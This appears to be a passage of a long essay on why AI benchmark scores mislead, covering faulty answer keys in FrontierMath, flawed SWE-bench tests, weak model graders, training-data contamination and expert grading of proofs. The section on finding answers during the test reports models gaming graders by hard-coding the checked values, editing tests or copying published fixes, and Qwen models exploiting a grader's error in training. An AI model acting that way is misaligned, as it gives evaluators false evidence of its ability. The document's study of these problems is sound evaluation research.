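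A few months later, in May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that a larger, AI-assisted audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the flags. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350, leaving 338. The changes affected 43% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4, so the errors were not confined to the most obscure mathematics.

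Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports similar rankings, with higher scores for all models. The formula predicts this when $m$ is near zero and the errors affect all models alike. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the corrections. The most striking reported increase is for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives scores of about 35.4% before the correction and 72.5% after, taking the second from a secondary leaderboard. The consultancy attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems. Epoch AI's newsletter confirms that scores rose but doesn't give both scores for this model. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which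 reports Epoch AI's results, puts the later score at about 75%.

That explanation doesn't quite work. A score of 35.4% on 48 problems means 17 correct answers. Epoch AI removed seven of the problems and corrected up to twelve others. Even on the very generous assumption that GPT-5.5 had already solved all twelve without getting credit, and that none of its 17 successes was removed, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. If it did only as well on the corrected problems as on the others, the score would be nearer 58%. Something else probably contributed, such as chance (the standard error on 41 problems is about 7 points) or different test settings.

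The errors explain much more of the rise in scores on the lower tiers, which have seven times as many problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old Tiers 1 to 3. Dividing that by the 57% of problems that needed no correction predicts a score of 91% with a correct answer key, and the secondary leaderboard shows 87.7%. The settings may have differed here too, but the errors alone could plausibly account for the 35-point rise.

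If so, errors in the answer key had capped scores on the old Tiers 1 to 3 at about 57%, without anyone knowing. Before the audit, OpenAI's own comparison put its four models between 47.6% and 52.4%. The models were already close to the cap, though their similar scores looked like stagnation.

An earlier analysis shows how easy it is to mistake such a ceiling for a limit of the models. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI pooled its runs of many models and found that 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. GPT-5's total was levelling off after 32 runs. To check whether more tries would help, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch AI took 10% as a cautious error rate and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach.

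Because the true error rate was over 40%, wrong answer keys could account for most of the problems that no model had solved. GPT-5's extra runs on problems with wrong keys would have failed whether or not it could do the mathematics. The models of October 2025 might still have failed the repaired versions, but their failures on the original problems were much weaker evidence of a limit than they seemed.

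### Software tests that are too strict or too lax

Coding benchmarks use a set of tests as the answer key. A test may fail a correct program because it requires something the task never mentioned, or pass a faulty one because it checks too little. The first error lowers the score and the second raises it, so the total can look reasonable even when many programs were graded wrongly.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to try to remove such faults. It had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, and kept 500. Each task gives the model a description of a bug and the surrounding code. The hidden tests come from human programmers' original fix.

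OpenAI re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the task description didn't mention.

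One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The original programmers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, but the name isn't in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does. In another task, the original repair fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

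The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If all 82 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The true limit may be higher, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by having seen the projects' code or release notes in training.

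OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for these tasks, before a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286. They had to form their own opinion from the task, the tests and the original repair before looking at the automated analysis.

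The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Yet the best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 tasks) in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible pass rate would be about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least about 10% of the full set.

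| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks the model must have passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose tests check too little | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes still unexplained, at least | 26 | 36 |

So even if the model passed every sound task and every task with lax tests, that would not account for its full score. It must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. If a test requires a particular function name, a program can still pass by happening to use it, and a good programmer can sometimes guess the name from the style of the surrounding code. A model may also have memorized the original fix, though OpenAI found less evidence of this than on SWE-bench Verified.

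The 80.3% could therefore overstate or understate the model's ability. For example, suppose 20% of tasks have tests that are too strict, 10% have tests that are too lax, and models pass 95% of the lax ones. A model that solves 90% of the properly tested tasks and passes 40% of the strict ones would score 80.5%. A model that solves only 80% of the properly tested tasks but passes 75% of the strict ones, perhaps because it guesses names well, would also score 80.5%. Without task-level results and corrected tests, a reader can't tell which of these models produced the score.

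A rise of 57 points is too large for faulty tests alone to explain, since the same tests applied at the start and the end. Models surely got better at these tasks. Small differences near 80% are harder to interpret, because at that level a better guess about hidden requirements can raise the score as much as better programming.

### Graders that fail to recognise a correct answer

A grader can produce wrong scores even when the answer key is correct. Simple programs can compare letters or whole numbers, but the same mathematical answer can take many forms, so evaluators often use a second language model to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the stored one.

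Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested this arrangement on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. A mathematician first reviewed all the problem statements twice and edited 647 of them (14.6%). Many of the edits dealt with formatting or missing information, so 14.6% is not the rate of wrong answer keys. The mathematician also tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for ordinary grading. Some asked for a proof but had a stored answer such as "Yes, proven", and others referred to a picture missing from the dataset.

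Some reasonable answers to the tagged problems received no credit. In 28 cases, GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the missing picture, but one grader marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. On a problem that asked for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rules, but it got no points because it did not equal the exact value.

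Ballon and colleagues then set those problems aside and had five models answer the remaining 4,181. They graded the answers with both Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained for the job, and the more recent GPT-5 mini. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. They excluded cases where the problem or answer key was at fault and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest.

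That number is easy to misread. The graders agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge was not wrong 96.4% of the time. It was nearly always the one at fault when the two differed. Most often it failed to see that two expressions were equal. Sometimes this took no more than simplifying a fraction. A harder case required knowing that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1)=\left\lceil\frac{n(n+1)}{3}\right\rceil,$$

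which the mathematicians themselves verified with the help of several language models.

Omni-Judge's errors changed the ranking, unlike those in FrontierMath. GPT-5's overall score hardly depended on the grader, because mistakes in its favour roughly cancelled those against it. But on the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. With GPT-5 mini as grader, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place. A wrong key usually affects every model that solves the question, but a grader's errors can depend on how each model writes its answers.

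A better grader can also follow the answer key more closely when the key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs but omits $(9,2)$, which also works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general description that covers all the solutions. GPT-5 mini, which had been instructed to treat the key as correct, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for the wrong reasons. In the 100 disagreements, the mathematicians came across 11 wrong or incomplete keys.

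Checking a final answer against a correct key is easier than solving the problem, so for final answers it is only partly true that a grader must keep up with the models it marks, as the paper's title suggests. Replacing Omni-Judge with a newer small model removed most of the trouble here. Benchmark builders can also ask for answers in a form that ordinary software can compare, as FrontierMath does, although the grading fault of January 2026 shows that this method needs checking too. Judging whole proofs or research papers is much harder for a model.

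Another option is to have a program check a proof instead of storing an answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 mathematical problems stated in Lean, a language that makes this possible. The remaining risk is that a problem was translated into Lean incorrectly, in which case the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. AI produced 18 of the translations, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

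### Who finds the errors, and who decides

People had already checked most of these questions, often carefully. Humanity's Last Exam drew on more than 1,000 subject experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. After its release, researchers at FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The estimate covers only those two subjects. If it is right, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score about 70% on them. The later rolling version fixed some questions, but scores on the original still depend on the old answers.

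Later audits find so much more partly because the models have improved. The formula for $f$ above gives the chance that the key is at fault when a model's answer disagrees with it. At FrontierMath's error rate of 42%, when the best models could solve about 2% of the problems, under 1% of their failures pointed to a bad problem, so reading them would have revealed little. For a model that can solve 90%, the figure is 79%. A strong model's failures are therefore an easy way to find problems worth checking, and the same model can help check them by running tests or rederiving an answer many times.

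People still have to decide which flags are right. In coding, this takes more than technical knowledge, because whether a task description is unfair or just leaves something for a competent programmer to work out depends on what the benchmark should demand. OpenAI's agents read the surrounding code to tell the two apart, and the engineers seem to have confirmed the agents' judgement that these tasks were broken. But the engineers and agents often disagreed about what was wrong, and their labels overlapped in 74% of cases. OpenAI escalated disagreements for further investigation.

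OpenAI's commercial interest is another reason to want independent people in that role. The company competes on these leaderboards, so it benefits from a finding that bad tests caused its models' failures. Its audit of SWE-Bench Pro does not look self-serving, since OpenAI also reported tests that were too easy to pass and withdrew its endorsement of a benchmark on which scores were rising fast. Still, the engineers were working on OpenAI's audit, from a list produced by OpenAI's own filter.

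Audits that start from failures also miss errors that let wrong answers pass. If a model makes the same mistake as the question's author, its answer matches the key, and if a test is too lax, a faulty program passes. The audit reviews neither. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified selected tasks this way, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. Even on SWE-Bench Pro, where the filter looked at more than failures, the engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Corrections based mainly on failures tend to raise scores, because they restore credit that models deserved without removing credit they didn't deserve. Somebody has to read a sample of the answers that passed to find that undeserved credit.

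## Scores raised by exposure to the test

Lax tests can give any model undeserved credit, but a particular model's score can also be inflated because the model has been exposed to the test. The most familiar case is contamination, where the model's training data contains test questions, answers or close variants. A model may also have been trained on a test's format until it scores higher than its general ability would suggest, or it may find the answer or a flaw in the grader during the test.

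In the simplest case, suppose that a model can answer a share $a$ of the questions without help and remembers the answers to a share $c$ of them, which are no easier or harder than the rest. Its score is

$$s = a + c(1-a).$$

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorized none of the test answers scores 60%, while a model with a true accuracy of 55% that has memorized a fifth of them scores 64% and ranks higher. If both had memorized a fifth, they would score 68% and 64%, so the scores would be too high but the order would be right. Much of the argument about contaminated benchmarks is over whether competing models have had similar exposure to the test.

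### Reciting the repairs in SWE-bench Verified

A model's training data can include a public benchmark's questions and answers word for word. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from popular open-source projects whose fixes are public.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized these tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to get details from the model it was questioning. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

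All three models reproduced details of some tasks, though some of the published examples are stronger evidence of exposure than others. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames in Django, a web framework, along with the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that contained most of the fix, but its answer also included a detail missing from the hint, that the fix covered missing passwords. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word, but the comment came from old code that the fix deleted, and models can read that code when they take the test.

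The nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved provided further evidence of exposure to the test. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included a note that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Requirements that can't be worked out from the task are a good way to detect memorization, because a model without inside knowledge will nearly always miss them.

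OpenAI's probe shows that leakage happened, but OpenAI published only examples, without a count, so we can't tell how much of an 80% score leakage explains. *What's in a Benchmark?*, a 2026 paper on SWE-bench, cites a more direct comparison by Liang and colleagues, who found that o3-mini could repair most of the benchmark's issues but did worse on issues from elsewhere. Memorisation could explain this drop, but the other issues may also have been harder.

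*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) avoids the risk of using an interrogator that already knows the answer. Human experts split each task description into pieces, ordered from general to specific. The model sees a few more pieces each round but has no access to the code, fix or tests. The researchers sort what it recalls into four levels: nothing useful, the affected files or symbols, the logic of the repair, and the changed lines or test details. Recalling the changed lines replaces most of a programmer's work, which is a bigger advantage than the searching saved by recalling which file to open.

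### What contamination detectors miss

Questioning a model reveals memorized text only if the model recites it. Statistical detectors use subtler signs, most often that a model assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to comparable new text. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated.

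In one experiment, researchers turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, into a reasoning model by training it on worked solutions from a stronger model. They also trained a contaminated version, adding solutions to half the questions in each of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for the clean one. The researchers then tested whether detection methods could distinguish the questions the contaminated model had seen from the other half. A method that assumes access to similar training data scored 89%, and several simpler methods scored about 73%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

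But developers usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning. After a short round of it on clean problems, all the detectors did worse, and further rounds weakened them more. Most of the score inflation remained. The contaminated model averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same further training.

When the team instead contaminated a finished reasoning model, nearly all the detectors performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident about unseen questions of the same kind, so the ones it had trained on no longer stood out. The team used small models and contaminated them deliberately, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often developers do this. Even so, it shows that a clean result from a detector is rather weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

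### Contests newer than the model

Removing every exact copy of a test from the training data may still leave translations, rewordings or the same problems with different numbers. A search for matching text will miss many of these close variants. There is also no agreed line between a close variant and ordinary practice material.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by using questions that did not exist when the developer trained the model. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each contest. It reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, with four attempts per problem on the contests that ask for a final answer.

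One study looked for contamination in older contests by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 results, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less famous and so probably less common in training data.

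All the models answered the same 30 questions in each year, so their excess scores are not independent evidence. AIME 2024 may have suited language models better than it did people, which would have raised many scores together. This explanation is much less plausible for a gap of 40 points.

New contests can be contaminated too. Balunovic and colleagues found problems similar to eight from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT 2025 online. The eight AIME problems are worth 27 percentage points, but most were easy, and strong models would probably have solved them anyway. A contest also guards against contamination only for models released before it. The leaderboard flags models released later. GPT-5, which came first in the paper's main comparison with 95% on AIME 2025, was released months after that contest.

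Evaluators can also rewrite old problems, for instance by changing a condition so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the new version is no harder but the score falls sharply, the model may have been relying on memory. Balunovic and colleagues object that a rewritten problem usually needs the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has learned the original's solution keeps some advantage.

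### The dispute over Qwen and MATH-500

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, this raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

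Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models completed the rest exactly.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

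Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often when the question itself had been cut off. This is very strong evidence that the problems had leaked into its training data.

Leakage has not been shown to explain the gains from random rewards. To test whether it does, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that the gains from random rewards came from leakage rather than Qwen's mathematical ability. But novelty was not the only difference between these expressions and competition problems. The answers had so many decimal places that Qwen almost never earned an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so the team had to give partial credit for close answers.

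Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B's performance even without leakage. They used the Operation problems from KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. When the problems were truncated, the model could not complete any of them exactly.

| Reward during training | MATH-500 | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8% | 27.2% |
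| Correct answers | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% |
| Correct layout only | 55.3% | 37.2% |

On both tests, random rewards produced about half the gain of correct ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues think random rewards work when a model can already solve many of the problems within a few attempts. The completion check can't rule out that the training data contained close variants of the test problems, but their result is hard to explain by contamination alone.

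The last row of the table points to another cause, since rewarding only the layout of the answer produced nearly half the full gain on MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had also noticed that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to its original score without the template. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) likewise reports significant gains from rewarding only format and length. A developer can therefore raise a score by teaching a model how to present its answers, which a search for leaked questions would not detect.

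Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the strength of the model matters more than contamination. A distilled Llama model (one trained on a stronger model's outputs) rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, before its training collapsed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they also state that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. More usefully, they found that a smaller Qwen model, also potentially contaminated, did not make similar gains, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce them.

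Some evidence of memorization comes from inside the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that interfering with certain layers of Qwen2.5-Math models lowered scores on contaminated benchmarks but not on clean ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. Contamination probably contributed to the gains on MATH-500, but similar gains seem possible without it. Either way, Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 is a poor measure of its mathematical ability, and a training method that raises scores only for Qwen on old benchmarks may have taught the model very little.

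### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" for a broader problem. Two models may never have trained on a benchmark's questions, but one may have trained on far more material like them, such as thousands of similar multiple-choice questions. That model will score higher even if it is weaker in general. Such training is legitimate and leaves no copied text for an evaluator to detect. Developers also rarely disclose their training data, so evaluators usually cannot correct for the difference.

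Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same preparation instead of trying to detect earlier exposure. For each of 24 benchmarks with separate training questions, they trained 61 open models on those questions for five passes, used a validation set to choose the best version of each model, and then ran the test. This produced 1,464 trained models.

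They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's $\tau$. If the benchmarks put a share $q$ of all pairs of models in the same order, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = 2q - 1.$$

After the extra training, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks disagreed on 12% of model pairs instead of 24%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of the same subject had ranked the models quite differently before all of them received the extra training. Unequal preparation therefore seems to account for about half of the disagreement.

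Applying this to the leading reasoning models would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters and mainly multiple-choice tests, and they left out six benchmarks where training had odd effects, for instance where it failed to help many of the models. The method also requires permission to train the model and a large supply of practice questions. They required at least 1,000 per benchmark, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions.

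The result also measures something different from an ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues call it a model's potential, meaning how well the model can do after adaptation. That matters to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents, but someone who will use the model as it comes needs the ordinary score, which includes any advantage from the developer's preparation.

### Finding the answer during the test

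A model that has not memorized a test can still get credit without doing the intended work, because the prompt sometimes contains the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, whose issue report includes the exact code needed for the repair. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites an analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote for the original SWE-bench. In 32.67% of cases, the issue description contained the complete solution. People can catch such cases just by reading the prompts, but partial hints are harder to classify. Real bug reports often suggest a fix, so a benchmark without hints would be less realistic.

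An agent may also look up the answer. It can search for the published fix if it has internet access, or copy the fix from a later version of the project if the test machine holds one. Evaluators can cut off access and read the agent's logs, but logs of long tasks are tedious to check, and a copied fix may look much like an original one.

A model can also get a passing grade without solving the problem. It can write a program that only returns the values the tests check for, or, if it has enough access, change the tests themselves. Incomplete tests make this easier. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed, which may not cover everything a repair affects. In one task, SymPy wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates. Some patches passed the tests even though they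 also removed the error in cases where it was justified.

*What's in a Benchmark?* cites work finding that, on average across three systems, 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified were wrong. At that rate, about six points of an 80% score would come from wrong patches. Most of these could be ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to exploit the grader. Extra tests or expert review can show that a patch is wrong, but detecting an attempt to exploit the grader may require the record of how the agent produced the patch, and sometimes even that record is not enough.

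Exploitation also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to exploit a grader's error during training if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers the error. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its grader even after researchers primed it to, but similar-sized Qwen models didn't resist. A grader that worked well for last year's models may therefore be unsafe for stronger ones, and its flaws may help some models much more than others.

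### When rankings survive bad scores

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the train-before-test paper, accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks but still defends them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The models that won on ImageNet really were better, even though researchers had put test sets online and competed on them for years. According to statistical theory, test sets should have been locked away, and competing on them for so long should have made the results worthless.

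Hardt argues that model rankings carry over to new data even when scores do not, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matched those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web pictures that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

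MathArena offers some support for this in reasoning models. The rank correlations among AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, another university-run contest, were all above 0.8. Scores differed a lot between contests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro getting 87.5% on AIME and 58.1% on CMIMC. Individual models can also change rank a lot even when the correlation across a wide range of models is high. Among the twelve models in the main table, GLM 4.5, an open model, ranked second on AIME and ninth on CMIMC.

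The defence works best when the models have had similar preparation, the tests are similar and the gaps between scores are larger than chance would produce. ImageNet met the first condition because competitors trained on the same pictures. In the formula above, $c$ can reverse the order of two models only if it differs between them. Hardt himself says that unknown training data threatens the rankings of language models, and that the remedy is to prepare the models equally.

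He also warns about leaderboards that combine many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over several tests. Adding a weak model that happens to beat the top model on one test worsens the top model's average rank. The top model can then lose first place, even though none of the existing models has changed. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

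Even a perfectly stable ranking does not show how capable the models are, because the order could be the same whether the best model solved 90% of new problems or 30%. A developer choosing between two training methods may need only the order, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it will be wrong. Koyejo makes the same distinction in *Compass and certificate*, where a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use.

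### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping questions private should prevent accidental leakage, although Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones. Privacy also means outsiders must trust whoever holds the questions. FrontierMath became the best-known example of this problem when people learned that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tests, had paid for it and could see most of the answers.

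Epoch AI described its arrangement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it got only after the benchmark was announced in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more, since the contract allowed it to say that an AI company was the sponsor.

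There is a reasonable case for such funding, because hard original problems are expensive. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, and its account contains no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But OpenAI had access to problems that its competitors could not see, and Balunovic and colleagues cite this kind of selective access as a reason to prefer public contests.

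The holdout set protects the solutions more than the questions. OpenAI could still have people solve the 50 problems or write similar ones for training. But Wang and colleagues found that training on worked solutions inflated scores, while a short period of reinforcement learning on the test questions made no significant difference. Withholding the solutions is therefore probably more important than withholding the questions.

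With 50 problems, the holdout can detect only large effects. If a model scores around 50%, the gap between the holdout and the other 250 problems must be about 15 points to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. By the formula above, the model would have to have memorized the answers to about 30% of the accessible problems before such a gap was likely to appear. Publishing both scores would still be worthwhile. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a similar rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

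FrontierMath's faulty problems accidentally provide a better check. A model that had memorised the stored answers would reproduce the wrong ones too, so it could score well above the 57% cap on the old Tiers 1 to 3. OpenAI's best reported score before the corrections was below that cap, which is good evidence against large-scale memorisation. However, a model that had memorised only a few answers would have scored about the same as one that had memorised none.

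## The case for human judgement, and how experts mark reasoning

Most of the faults described so far arise because a program compares a model's output with something stored in advance. An expert can judge the work without a stored answer. Rodman, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai state the case for human judgement very strongly in the title of their article in the medical journal NEJM AI, *When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way*.

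Written out, the case for human evaluation rests on four premises:

1. Much of the work that people want from reasoning models has no short answer for a program to check.
2. The quality of this work depends on the reasoning as well as the result.
3. Suitable experts can judge that quality accurately, and they mostly agree with each other.
4. No program or model can judge it as well for less money.

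In its piece on classic reasoning benchmarks, Epoch AI accepts that useful work often lacks a short answer, and proposes that evaluators borrow practices in which people already judge each other's work. A model could compete for a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, a place in a law review or a short-story prize. These institutions have judges and standards, but they also have their own aims. A prize committee has to choose among that year's entries, so a win shows that one entry beat its rivals but doesn't show how often the model could win again.

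The claim that no cheaper judge can replace human experts is more contentious. KevinMD's *The promise and perils of AI in health care* (2025), an opinion piece, objects that medical benchmarks such as HealthBench use AI to decide whether another AI's answers are clinically appropriate. It calls this circular because nobody has first shown that the judge is reliable. But researchers can compare a model's marks with experts' on a sample, and use the model only if the two match closely. The experts then remain the standard without having to read every answer. The objection therefore supports a smaller role for people than "the only way" suggests.

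Whether experts judge accurately and agree with each other depends a good deal on how they do the marking.

### Marking a proof, step by step

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran four systems on ten problems and received 39 solutions. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the marking in unusual detail.

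They first asked the problems' contributors to suggest referees, and recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. Anyone who knows a field well enough to mark research in it may also have a stake in it. One referee of a geometry problem was shocked that a solution cited two older papers but not the referee's own. This was evidently Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem and whose recent proof the solution closely followed. Because the proof was his, he was probably both the best person to notice the borrowing and the one with most reason to mind it.

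The marking scheme had four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. When some referees asked where minor revisions ended, the organisers said a revision was minor if the referee was so confident that a competent mathematician could fix the error that nobody would need to review the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

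The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to make it harder for the referees to favour a company. But the referees knew that AI had written every solution, so a prejudice for or against AI writing could have raised or lowered all the marks. The organisers could have checked for this by including some human proofs.

Two or three referees marked each solution. They met in person for two days but had to reach their own verdicts, and could ask each other only for mathematical clarification. The editors then read the reports and settled on a single grade. In one difficult case, a proof about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence) relied on a supposedly published result that does not appear in the literature. The referees thought the result was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it. They debated whether the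 proof needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it.

This procedure is slow and laborious. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, says that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, and quotes one of the organisers calling the grading of AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". *IMProofBench* (2025) took less work by having each problem's author mark the solutions from 0 to 3. The author knows the problem best, but disagreement between markers can't be measured when there is only one.

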